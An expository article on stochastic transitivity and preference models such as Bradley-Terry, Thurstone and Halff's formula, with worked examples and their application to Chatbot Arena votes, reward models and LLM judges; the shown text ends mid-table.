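# Stochastic transitivity and whether pairwise preference data satisfies it

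## Pairwise comparisons and the probabilities behind them

Stochastic transitivity is a family of conditions on choice probabilities, which describe how often a person, a group or a machine picks one option over another. Ordinary transitivity applies to fixed relations. If A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. But someone who picks A over B today may pick B tomorrow, so stochastic transitivity applies to tendencies. If A is usually chosen over B, and B is usually chosen over C, then A should usually be chosen over C. The weak, moderate and strong forms differ in how often A must be chosen over C.

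Psychologists have modelled such choices since the 1920s, when L. L. Thurstone used them to measure attitudes and perceptions. AI developers now collect very large numbers of pairwise judgements of what language models write and turn them into one score for each answer or model. These scores rank the answers or models in a single order, but whether the judgements fit such an order is an empirical question.

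### Why compare instead of score

A developer can ask someone to grade an answer, say from 1 to 7, but often asks which of two answers is better instead. On the public website Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a visitor types a question, reads the answers of two anonymous models and votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site uses this design because it is hard to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard, and a vote between two answers doesn't require one.

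Experiments support this. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on an online marketplace for small jobs, with 100 people per task, and randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to compare pairs. To compare error rates, they converted the numbers into pairwise comparisons. On distances between cities, direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time, while those derived from numerical estimates were wrong 46% of the time. Comparing was also faster (a median of 84 seconds against 305). On other tasks the gap in error was smaller, such as 13% against 17% for guessing ages from photographs, but comparing produced fewer errors in all seven. However, each comparison yields only one bit of information, so Shah and colleagues recommend comparing only where its noise is low enough to make up for that.

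Grading standards can also change over time while preferences stay the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters can pick a winner, declare a tie, or say that both answers are bad. Over the whole period, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad", and for a given pair that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

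The advantage can disappear when the raters are machines, because a comparison magnifies small differences, including ones that should not count. Many developers ask a language model, called a judge, which of two outputs is better. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took the answer that a judge had rated lower, rewrote it to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and tested the judge again. Across four judges, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two answers and in about 9% when it scored each one alone. These answers could not be checked against a correct solution, so some of the rewrites may have deserved to win. In a second test, where the two answers were equal in quality by design, the judges gave both the same score in 85 to 93% of cases but called a tie in only 2 to 7% of direct comparisons.

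Comparisons also have no zero point, so two people can give identical preferences even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all (Cattelan, 2012, *Models for Paired Comparison Data*).

### From a choice to a probability

The answer to a pairwise comparison may change when the question is repeated, because attention slips, the two texts are nearly equal, or a different person answers and cares about different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree about a pair. Thurstone's model gives one simple explanation of this variation. Each item has a fixed quality, each comparison adds new random noise to the difference in quality, and the sign of the total determines the choice. The noise rarely changes the choice when the difference is large, but makes it close to a coin toss when the difference is small.

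So a record of "A beat B" is one draw from a process, and the thing to study is the probability that A beats B. Write it p(A,B). If the rater must choose, p(A,B) and p(B,A) add to 1. A preference matrix is the table of all these probabilities. Here is an invented one for three responses to the same prompt, where each entry is the probability that the rater chooses the row over the column:

| | A | B | C |
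|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| **B** | 0.27 | – | 0.62 |
| **C** | 0.18 | 0.38 | – |

The majority relation ignores the margins in this table. A stands above B in the majority relation when p(A,B) is at least one half. In the example, A stands above both B and C, and B stands above C. The same would be true if all three winning probabilities were 0.51. When the probability is exactly one half, each item stands above the other, which is a tie.

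The entries of a preference matrix have to be estimated from counts of choices. Cattelan analyses a survey of 303 students in Vienna who said, for each pair among six foreign universities, where they would rather spend a semester. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. London's share is 186 of 277, or 0.67, if the undecided students are left out, and 0.66 if they are split evenly, as Cattelan does for a first analysis. Chatbot Arena has treated ties similarly, counting each as one win and one loss, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025).

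Each figure is a frequency that estimates the probability. With 277 independent answers, its standard error is about 0.03, so the counts are compatible with a true probability from roughly 0.62 to 0.73. With a single answer, the frequency is 0 or 1, whatever the probability is. A table of frequencies can therefore violate a transitivity condition that the underlying probabilities satisfy.

### Whose probability it is

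A value of 0.67 can arise in different ways. If one rater judges the same pair a hundred times and picks A 67 times, the value measures how much that rater wavers. If a hundred raters judge the pair once each and 67 pick A, there may be no wavering at all, because those 67 could be certain of A and the other 33 equally certain of B. With one answer per person, nobody can tell how much of the split is indecision and how much is disagreement.

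A consistent ordering is a single ranking of all the items, ties allowed, that agrees with every pairwise preference it is meant to explain. Repeated answers from one rater are evidence about whether that person has such an ordering, while single answers from many raters are evidence about whether the population has one. People who each have a consistent ordering may not share the same one. Surveys often fall between these two cases. Each Vienna student compared up to fifteen pairs, so one student's answers are not independent, and much of Cattelan's review concerns models that allow for this dependence.

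A judge model offers another way to estimate these probabilities. It generates text by sampling from a probability distribution over possible next words or word fragments, so a developer can ask the same question many times and count the verdicts. Unlike a person, the model can answer each time with no memory of earlier rounds. The developer can also read the probability of each verdict directly from the model instead of counting. Tripathi and colleagues did this for "A", "B" and "tie", and they ran every pair twice, once in each order.

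Judge models often show an order effect, a change in the choice caused by which option comes first. *Who can we trust?* (2026) points out that the raw probabilities for a pair may then fail to add to 1. For example, a judge might pick A with probability 0.80 when A comes first and B with probability 0.50 when B comes first, for a total of 1.3. Averaging A's probability over both orders corrects this, giving p(A,B) = (0.80 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.65 and p(B,A) = 0.35. The corrected probability still describes only one model under one wording of the question and does not estimate what people would choose.

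### Single responses and whole systems

In the table above, A, B and C are three fixed texts written for one prompt. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from this response-level probability, which is how likely one response to a given prompt is to beat another.

On a leaderboard the items are whole models, and each probability is an average over prompts, answers and voters. Chiang and colleagues define a win matrix whose entries are the probabilities that a person prefers one model to another when the site shows that pair. Two votes behind the same entry may have no prompt, answer or voter in common. Suppose model A beats model B on 90% of programming questions and 30% of requests for poems. If visitors ask for the two equally often, A wins 60% of the time, which is not its win rate on either kind of request. If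 four fifths of the requests are about programming, A wins 78% of the time, even though the models and the voters' tastes are the same.

This also limits what one can infer from repeated votes. Chen and colleagues could track the same voter's choices between the same two models over several months, but this is still a system-level comparison because the site does not show the voter the same two responses again.

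Votes are also spread thinly over pairs. Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. If those votes were split equally among 50 opponents, each pair would get 20, and a frequency based on 20 votes has a standard error of about 0.11. Leaderboards therefore need to combine results from different pairs.

### The Bradley-Terry model

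The usual way is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a single score s and sets

p(A,B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. It maps any difference to a number between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero to one half. If A has a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1 and p(A,B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Adding 100 to both scores would not change this probability, because it depends only on the difference. Thurstone's model has the same form but uses the normal cumulative distribution function instead of the logistic function.

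If C has a score of 0, the formula gives 0.62 for B over C and 0.82 for A over C, which completes the invented matrix above. The three probabilities depend on only two score differences, so the model assumes that any two of the probabilities determine the third. If raters had chosen A over C only 60% of the time, with the other two entries unchanged, no set of scores could have reproduced the matrix.

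Reward models apply the formula to responses. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score r. Developers use these scores to train a language model towards responses that people prefer. Each of the reward model's training examples consists of a prompt x, the response y⁺ that the rater chose and the response y⁻ that the rater rejected. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where σ is the logistic function. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

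Arena fits the same model to votes between AI systems. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that plain win rates would be unfair to a system that happened to meet strong opponents. Bradley-Terry scores correct for the strength of the opposition and also rank systems that never met. If A beats B and B beats C, the fit puts A above C. The site multiplies the scores by 400 and adds 1,000, which makes them look like chess ratings. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, calls this step purely cosmetic. Arena also sells evaluations, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this service has reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue.

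### Does one ordering stand behind the data?

A fitting procedure can return scores whether or not the model suits the data. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training looks for the model's closest possible match to the true probabilities, averaged over the pairs in the data. Scores from a poor match look no different from good ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitive preferences among the model's assumptions and calls them "often violated in practice".

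The Vienna counts show how hard this can be to judge by eye. Among students with a preference, London beat Paris 186 to 91 and Paris beat Milan 121 to 59. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those results imply that London should beat Milan 81% of the time, which is very close to the observed 80%.

In the same survey, St. Gallen beat Barcelona with 52% and Barcelona beat Milan with 56%, so St. Gallen should have beaten Milan with about 58%. It got only 51%, less than the winner's share in either of the other two comparisons. Cattelan's fitted scores put Barcelona slightly above St. Gallen, although St. Gallen won their direct comparison by 144 to 134. With fewer than 300 answers per pair, chance could easily produce a discrepancy of this size. It may also be that these students did not judge the three universities on a single scale, and the fitted scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation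 is right.

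## Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

The Bradley-Terry model determines p(A,C) from p(A,B) and p(B,C), while stochastic transitivity only sets a minimum for p(A,C), which is highest in the strong form.

### The three conditions

Take three items A, B and C for which p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least one half. Then:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires p(A,C) to be at least one half.
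- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires p(A,C) to be at least the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C).
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires p(A,C) to be at least the larger of the two.

A preference matrix satisfies a condition if the requirement holds for every three items and every way of labeling them A, B and C. The strong condition implies the moderate one because the larger of the two probabilities is at least as large as the smaller. The moderate condition implies the weak one because both probabilities are at least one half.

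Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, notes that the weak condition is equivalent to transitivity of the majority relation. This relation holds between any two items in at least one direction, so if it is transitive, it ranks the items, with ties allowed. The moderate and strong conditions keep this ranking and add requirements about how lopsided the choices must be.

Suppose that A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time:

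| Condition or model | What p(A,C) must be |
|---|---|
| Weak | at least 0.5 |
| Moderate | at least 0.6 |
| Strong | at least 0.7 |
| Bradley-Terry | exactly 0.778 |

The last figure comes from the Bradley-Terry model, where the odds of one item being preferred to another are the exponential of their score difference, so adding score differences multiplies the odds. The odds of A over B are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the odds of B over C are 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33. The odds of A over C are therefore 3.5, which gives a probability of 3.5/4.5 ≈ 0.778.

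In the Vienna survey, the six universities in Cattelan's table form 20 sets of three. Without the undecided students, all 20 sets satisfy the weak condition, and the majority relation ranks the universities London, Paris, St. Gallen, Barcelona, Milan, Stockholm. Nineteen sets satisfy the moderate condition and 18 the strong one. St. Gallen, Barcelona and Milan, whose results already looked odd under Bradley-Terry, fail both the moderate and strong conditions. St. Gallen, Barcelona and Stockholm fail only the strong condition. St. Gallen narrowly beat Barcelona, and Barcelona beat Stockholm with 66%, but St. Gallen got only 61% against Stockholm. The failures in both sets are small enough to be due to chance.

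The conditions also differ in how much they rule out, which He and Natenzon (2023) measure in *Moderate Utility* by counting the orders of probabilities each condition allows. Suppose the majority relation ranks three items A, B, C, and the winning probabilities p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(A,C) all differ. These probabilities can be ordered by size in six ways. The weak condition allows all six, the moderate condition allows the four in which p(A,C) is not the smallest, and the strong condition allows the two in which p(A,C) is the largest. The gap between the weak and moderate conditions grows quickly with the number of items. With four items, the moderate condition allows fewer than a quarter of the orders that the weak condition allows, and with five items, fewer than one in 17.

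Which condition holds matters when predicting the result for a pair that nobody has compared. If A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, the weak condition still allows A to beat C only 51% of the time. Under the moderate condition, A must beat C at least 95% of the time.

### Scores on an unknown scale

Replacing the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model with an unknown function F gives a wider class of models:

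p(A,B) = F(s(A) − s(B)),

where F can be any strictly increasing function with F(−x) = 1 − F(x). The last requirement makes p(A,B) and p(B,A) add to 1, and it makes F(0) equal to one half. Thurstone's model also belongs to this class, which has several names. Economists call its members Fechnerian models, after the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner, while Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, use the term linear stochastic transitivity.

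Every model in the class satisfies the strong condition. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least one half, then s(A) − s(B) and s(B) − s(C) are both at least zero. Their sum is s(A) − s(C), which is therefore at least as large as either of them. Since F is increasing, p(A,C) is at least as large as both p(A,B) and p(B,C).

With only three items, the class is hardly narrower than the strong condition. If p(A,B) is 0.6 and p(B,C) is 0.7, any value of p(A,C) above 0.7 and below 1 fits some choice of F. A fourth item adds constraints. Here is an invented matrix that satisfies the strong condition for every three of its items:

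| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| **B** | 0.30 | – | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| **C** | 0.25 | 0.40 | – | 0.60 |
| **D** | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | – |

No scores can produce it, whatever F is. A beats B more often than C beats D (0.70 against 0.60), so s(A) − s(B) would have to be larger than s(C) − s(D). Adding s(B) − s(C) to both sides shows that s(A) − s(C) would have to be larger than s(B) − s(D). But A beats C less often than B beats D (0.75 against 0.80), so s(A) − s(C) would also have to be smaller than s(B) − s(D).

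*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) sets out the full nested hierarchy of models and conditions. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are both score-difference models. All score-difference models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which implies moderate stochastic transitivity, which in turn implies weak stochastic transitivity.

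Bradley-Terry takes up very little of this space. He and Natenzon give an exact description of it, which the psychologist Duncan Luce proved in 1959. If no probability is zero, a preference matrix fits the Bradley-Terry model only if, for every three items,

p(A,B) × p(B,C) × p(C,A) = p(A,C) × p(C,B) × p(B,A).

The left side is the probability that three independent choices form a circular triad (A over B, B over C, C over A), and the right side is the probability of the same loop in the other direction. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.778, each side is 0.093. So even when the model holds exactly, nearly 19% of triples of choices are circular.

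If p(A,C) is 0.72 and the other two probabilities are still 0.6 and 0.7, the equation fails, so the Bradley-Terry model is false. But the strong condition holds, and a different F fits all three numbers. The same is true if p(A,C) is 0.90. A test that rejects Bradley-Terry may therefore have ruled out only the logistic form of F, and the raters' preferences may still satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Some differences between choices of F are too small to matter. Thurstone's model predicts 0.782 where Bradley-Terry predicts 0.778, and it would take more than 40,000 comparisons of A with C even to reduce the standard error to 0.002.

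### A corrected typo

The strong condition can also fail when the raters are behaving sensibly. Let A be an answer to some question, A′ the same answer with a typo corrected, and B an answer of similar quality in a different style. Suppose the probabilities are:

- p(A′,A) = 0.95
- p(A,B) = 0.50
- p(A′,B) = 0.52

A′ beats A and A ties with B, so the weak and moderate conditions require p(A′,B) to be at least 0.50, which it is. The strong condition fails because it requires at least 0.95. Every score-difference model also wrongly predicts that A′ beats B as often as it beats A, because A and B tie and must therefore have equal scores.

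Yet people can have these preferences without being confused. When they compare two versions of the same answer, the typo is the only difference, so almost everyone prefers the version without it, but a typo hardly matters when the choice is between two styles. The majority relation still gives a good ranking, with A′ first and the other two tied.

He and Natenzon trace this argument to Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who in 1958 described a consumer torn between two bundles of goods. A small addition to one bundle makes it clearly better than before but doesn't settle the choice. In a version attributed to the statistician L. J. Savage, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper then offers a second bicycle that differs from the first only in extras such as a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle but still can't choose between it and the pony.

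The psychologists Amos Tversky and Edward Russo produced the same pattern in a 1969 experiment. As He and Natenzon describe it, they showed prison inmates in Michigan pairs of rectangles and asked which had the larger area. Two rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and each was chosen half the time when the two were compared. A third was slightly larger than both. When it was paired with a rectangle of similar shape, 85% of the choices were correct, and when the shapes differed more, only 67% were. Under the strong condition, the two percentages should have been equal. Because area is a matter of fact, nobody could have been applying a different standard to different pairs, so the drop from 85% to 67% means that the same difference in area was harder to see.

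Henry Halff proposed a formula for this in 1976. It divides the difference in score by a distance between the two items:

p(A,B) = F((s(A) − s(B)) / d(A,B)).

The distance d measures how different two items are, apart from which is better. It must be the same in both directions, be zero only between an item and itself, and satisfy the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. For a fixed difference in score, a larger distance moves the probability closer to one half.

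The typo example fits this formula with a logistic F if A and B each have a score of 0, A′ has a score of 2.94, the distance between A and A′ is 1, and the distance from either of them to B is 37. Then A′ beats A with probability F(2.94), or about 0.95, and beats B with probability F(2.94/37), or about 0.52.

Halff showed that his formula always satisfies the moderate condition. Suppose that A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C. The score difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. By the triangle inequality, the distance between A and C is at most the sum of the distances for those two pairs. So the ratio of score difference to distance for A and C is at least the summed differences divided by the summed distances. That quotient lies between the ratios for the two pairs, just as the average speed of a journey lies between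 the speeds on its two legs. The ratio for A and C is therefore at least the lower of the other two, and because the probability rises with the ratio, the same holds for the probabilities.

He and Natenzon proved the converse, that if a preference matrix for a finite set of items satisfies the moderate condition, some choice of scores, distances and F reproduces it. They use a slightly stricter form of the condition, in which p(A,C) must be above the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C) whenever those two differ. It is impossible to distinguish the two forms with a finite amount of data. They also show that without the triangle inequality, the formula covers exactly the matrices that satisfy the weak condition. If all the distances are equal, the formula reduces to the score-difference models.

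Tversky's 1972 model, *elimination by aspects*, is a special case of Halff's formula and describes what a rater might be doing. The rater ignores every feature the two options share, picks one of the remaining features at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, and chooses the option that has it. Suppose A and B each have distinguishing features with a total weight of 12, and A′ is A with its spelling corrected, which adds a weight of 1. A then ties with B, and A′ beats B with probability 13/25, or 0.52. A′ and A differ only in spelling, so A′ always beats A, or nearly always if the rater sometimes slips.

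The theorem alone doesn't show that similarity causes violations of the strong condition. It guarantees only that some set of distances will fit, and one could always label those distances dissimilarity afterward. The explanation becomes convincing when someone can measure similarity independently, as with the shapes of the rectangles. He and Natenzon check this in two other datasets. In one, female túngara frogs chose between recorded mating calls. They preferred call B to call A in 63% of trials, A to C in 84%, and B to C in only 69%, which violates the strong condition but satisfies the moderate one. The formula fits these numbers only if A is closer to C than B is, and the measured speed and attractiveness of the calls show the same pattern. The other dataset, of choices between simple lotteries, gives the same result.

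When the data come from many people, differences between their preferences can also explain violations of the strong condition. Si cites an experiment on snacks in which KitKat beat M&M's in 84% of choices, M&M's beat fruit snacks in 58%, and KitKat beat fruit snacks in 61%. Similarity could account for this, since two chocolate sweets are easy to compare. The same figures could also arise if everyone had a fixed ranking, with some people always preferring chocolate and others fruit, and most people preferring KitKat to M&M's. Each person's choices would then satisfy the strong condition, even though the pooled data violate it.

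Leaderboard developers can also allow for similarity. Ameli and colleagues start from the strong condition, but one of their extensions divides the score difference between two chatbots by a spread specific to that pair. This spread is the standard deviation of the difference between the chatbots' performances, which are modeled as random, so it obeys the triangle inequality. The extended model is therefore a case of Halff's formula and guarantees only the moderate condition.

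### Ties at one half

All three conditions start from probabilities of at least one half, so they also apply to exact ties, which can make them stricter than they look. Suppose A ties with both B and C, while B beats C 70% of the time. Because C ties with A and A ties with B, the weak condition requires C to beat B at least half the time. C beats B only 30% of the time, so the condition fails. Si points out that it holds if the two ties become narrow losses, with A winning 49% of the time against each of the others. The majority relation then ranks the items B, C, A.

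Ties like these could easily arise from differences too small to notice. If B is slightly better than A, and A is slightly better than C, raters might guess on both pairs but still see the difference between B and C, which most people wouldn't call circular.

Ties have an even larger effect on the strong condition. *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I* (Ryan, 2016) proves that the strong condition is equivalent to a substitution rule. If A beats or ties with B, then A must do at least as well as B against every third item. If A and B tie, the rule applies both ways, so they must do equally well against every other item. The typo example violates this because A wins against A′ 5% of the time, while B wins against A′ 48% of the time.

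Some authors define the strong condition so that ties don't have this effect. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, apply it only when p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both strictly above one half, and then require p(A,C) to be strictly above both. Rastogi and colleagues require an ordering of the items, with tied items in whichever order works, in which a higher item does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. The typo example satisfies both definitions, because no three items meet Chen, Feng and Yu's starting requirement and the ordering A′, B, A works for Rastogi and colleagues' definition.

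That result depends on the exact tie. If p(A,B) is 0.51 instead of 0.50, the example violates the strong condition under all of these definitions and still satisfies the moderate one. The frogs' choices contain no ties and also violate the strong condition under every definition.

Tversky and Russo's theorem concerns models that give each item a score and make p(A,B) increase with A's score and decrease with B's, without requiring that only the difference matters. Such models are equivalent to a version of the strong condition in which strict inequalities imply a strict inequality. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both above one half, p(A,C) must be above the larger of them. He and Natenzon, like Si, call this version "strong", while Ryan calls it "strict" and keeps "strong" for the more common definition used here. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 2/3, the common definition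 is satisfied but the strict version is not. A score-difference model with a strictly increasing F cannot produce these probabilities, because the score difference between A and C would be larger than the other two.

The choice of definition has little effect when each pair has thousands of votes, because exact ties are rare. It matters more when each pair has only a few judgements. Suppose a developer runs a judge model once in each order and averages the two verdicts. A pair with no declared tie then scores 0 or 1 if the verdicts agree, and 0.5, an exact tie, if the order changes the verdict. The number of violations can then depend heavily on the definition.

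## What a violation says about a consistent ordering

In the corrected-typo example, the strong condition fails but the majority relation still ranks the answers sensibly. When the weak condition fails, no ranking of the items agrees with every majority. This can happen even when each rater's preferences are perfectly consistent, so it doesn't prove that the raters have inconsistent preferences.

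### The weak condition and the majority ranking

Under the weak condition, the majority relation is transitive. It gives a ranking if each item gets one point for itself and one for every other item it stands above. If A stands above B, then by transitivity A also stands above everything B stands above, so A has at least as many points as B. If A beats B more than half the time, A has more points, because A gets a point for itself and B gets none for A. Sorting the items by points therefore reproduces every majority, and two items have equal points only if they tie. Conversely, every ranking is transitive, so if the majority relation is a ranking, the weak condition holds.

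*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for reward models. The result requires only that the reward model give a higher score to whichever response the majority prefers, and it assumes no formula linking scores to probabilities. If there are no exact ties, such scores exist if and only if there is no majority cycle. A cycle therefore rules out Bradley-Terry and every other model in which the majority always favors the higher score.

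Without ties, checking every set of three items is enough to detect any loop, because every longer loop includes three items that form a loop themselves. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a loop. If A beats C, then A, C and D form a loop. Repeating this step reduces any longer loop to a loop of three.

A cycle may also involve only some of the items. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, three of which form a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%. The fourth beats each of the other three with majorities of 51 to 53%, so it is the majority's favorite even though no ranking fits all six comparisons.

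The number of loops also doesn't show how far the majority relation is from a ranking. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) imagine items numbered from 0 to 101, where the higher number wins every comparison except one. If 0 beats 2, there is one loop of three (2 beats 1, 1 beats 0, and 0 beats 2). If 0 beats 101 instead, there are 100 such loops, one for each number in between. In both cases, reversing one pair would restore the ranking.

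### From a majority cycle to the raters

The tempting inference goes like this:

1. The majority relation contains a cycle.
2. A chooser who has one fixed ordering, and makes errors less than half the time on every pair, cannot produce a cycle.
3. Therefore the choosers have no consistent ordering.

If a cycle is real and not an accident of small samples, it cannot come from a chooser who has one consistent ordering and errs on each pair less than half the time. If the chooser ranks A above B and errs on that pair with probability e, then p(A,B) is 1 − e, which is above one half whenever e is below one half. The majority choice on every pair therefore matches the ordering, even if some pairs are harder than others, so the majority choices cannot form a cycle.

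The limit of one half matters, because some kinds of noise exceed it. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that the weak condition holds if each item has its own fixed score and independent noise with the same distribution for every item. If the distributions differ, it can fail, as with a set of four dice known as Efron's dice:

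- A: 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0
- B: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3
- C: 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2
- D: 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1

Four dice can be numbered so that A beats B with probability 2/3, as do B against C, C against D, and D against A. If each die is scored by its average roll, A (2.67) ranks below B (3) but beats it two thirds of the time, so the scores predict the wrong winner for that pair at a rate of 2/3. Any single throw of all four dice gives four different numbers, which can be ranked from highest to lowest, so the loop appears only when many throws are pooled.

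The inference fails for the same reason. Its premises rule out one fixed ordering behind all the choices, but they allow several orderings, each of them consistent. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three answers as follows and never make mistakes:

| Raters | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| One third | B, C, A | B | B | C |
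| One third | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| **Majority** | none | A (2/3) | B (2/3) | C (2/3) |

Suppose a third of raters rank three items A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a two-thirds majority. The population has no consistent ordering even though every rater does. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785, so a majority cycle is also called a Condorcet cycle.

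Whether circular triads appear in the data depends on which raters judge which pairs. If each rater judges all three pairs, no rater's answers form a circular triad. If three raters picked at random each judge a different pair, their combined answers form one a third of the time. The loop in the table has probability (2/3)³ = 8/27 and its reverse has probability (1/3)³ = 1/27, which add up to 1/3.

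One person can produce the same matrix. Regenwetter and colleagues describe Jim, a doctoral student who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. Out of 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. Jim doubts her rationality until she explains that she always picks the place closer to where she has just taught. She teaches next to the alumni center on Mondays, the library on Wednesdays and the coffee shop on Fridays. Each day she ranks the three places by distance, which can't produce a cycle. Her ranking changes from day to day, and pooling the days creates the cycle.

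### What a mixture of rankings can produce

Both examples are mixtures of rankings, in which each choice follows some complete ranking but different choices may follow different ones. Such a mixture can't produce every preference matrix. Consider three statements: A is above B, B is above C, and C is above A. In any ranking without ties, at least one of them is true and at most two are. Averaged over any mixture of rankings, their probabilities must therefore add up to between 1 and 2. Since p(C,A) is 1 − p(A,C), this is the same as

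0 ≤ p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1.

For some mixture of rankings to reproduce the whole matrix, every three items must satisfy this condition, known as the triangle inequality. With up to five items, the condition is also sufficient. With six or more, the matrix must meet further requirements.

The three groups of raters are exactly at the limit, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. So if all three majorities in a loop are above two thirds, no mixture of rankings can explain them. Adding random errors to the mixture can't explain them either if each pair has a fixed error rate below one half, because such errors pull every majority toward one half.

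Matrices without a cycle can fail the test too. Jim considers another adviser, who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These choices satisfy the weak condition. But if this adviser also goes wherever is closest, A is farther than B on 10% of days and B is farther than C on 10%, so A must be closer than C on at least 80% of days, which contradicts the 70%. The choices therefore violate the triangle inequality, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* notes that a matrix can satisfy the weak condition without fitting any mixture of rankings, and that a matrix that fits a mixture can violate the weak condition.

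The moderate condition, however, does imply the triangle inequality. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least one half, their sum is at least 1, so subtracting p(A,C) leaves at least 0. The moderate condition also requires p(A,C) to be at least the smaller of the two, so subtracting it leaves at most the larger, which is at most 1. With up to five items, then, any matrix that satisfies the moderate condition could come from raters who each have a fixed ranking but rank the items differently from one another.

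Regenwetter and colleagues argue that researchers should use the mixture model, rather than the weak condition, to decide whether preferences are transitive. Transitivity is a claim about what someone prefers at a given moment. A person's preferences can change over time and still be consistent at each moment, but a majority taken over many moments can make this variation look like inconsistency. The mixture model requires a transitive ranking behind every choice and assumes nothing about which rankings are common. Psychologists had known for decades that a mixture of transitive rankings could produce an intransitive majority, a point that *Risky decision making* credits to a 1954 paper by May.

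The weak condition ignores margins, while the mixture model's triangle inequality depends on the exact probabilities, so the mixture model isn't simply a more forgiving test. With three items, the weak condition allows three quarters of the possible combinations of the three probabilities, and the triangle inequality allows two thirds. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010), a technical companion paper by the same researchers, recommends abandoning the weak condition as a model of individual transitive preferences. When the researchers applied their standard to Tversky's data and many later experiments, they found few significant violations.

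But failing the triangle inequality doesn't prove that preferences are cyclic. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that someone can be indifferent between two options and still have transitive preferences, but experiments usually force people to choose, so the model has to assume strict rankings. For five items, there are more than 1,000 times as many transitive relations as strict rankings.

The mixture model also does not allow for mistakes. The second adviser's choices could come from one fixed ordering (A, B, C) with error rates of 10%, 10% and 30%. Michael Birnbaum makes the general objection in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011). If people lift a 100-gram gold coin and a 105-gram gold coin once each, about 20% will judge the lighter coin to be heavier. Someone who then picks the lighter coin has misjudged the weights, but the mixture model would have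 to treat the choice as a real preference for less gold.

### Cyclic answers that pass the test

Birnbaum agrees that the weak condition is the wrong test of transitivity, and that the evidence for intransitive preferences is weak. But he argues that the triangle inequality has a similar flaw because it too uses only the probabilities for separate pairs. He imagines an experiment with 100 blocks of trials, each of which includes all three pairs once. Here are two people who could have taken part:

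| Choices within a block | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, A over C | 33 | 0 |
| A over B, C over B, C over A | 33 | 0 |
| B over A, B over C, C over A | 34 | 0 |
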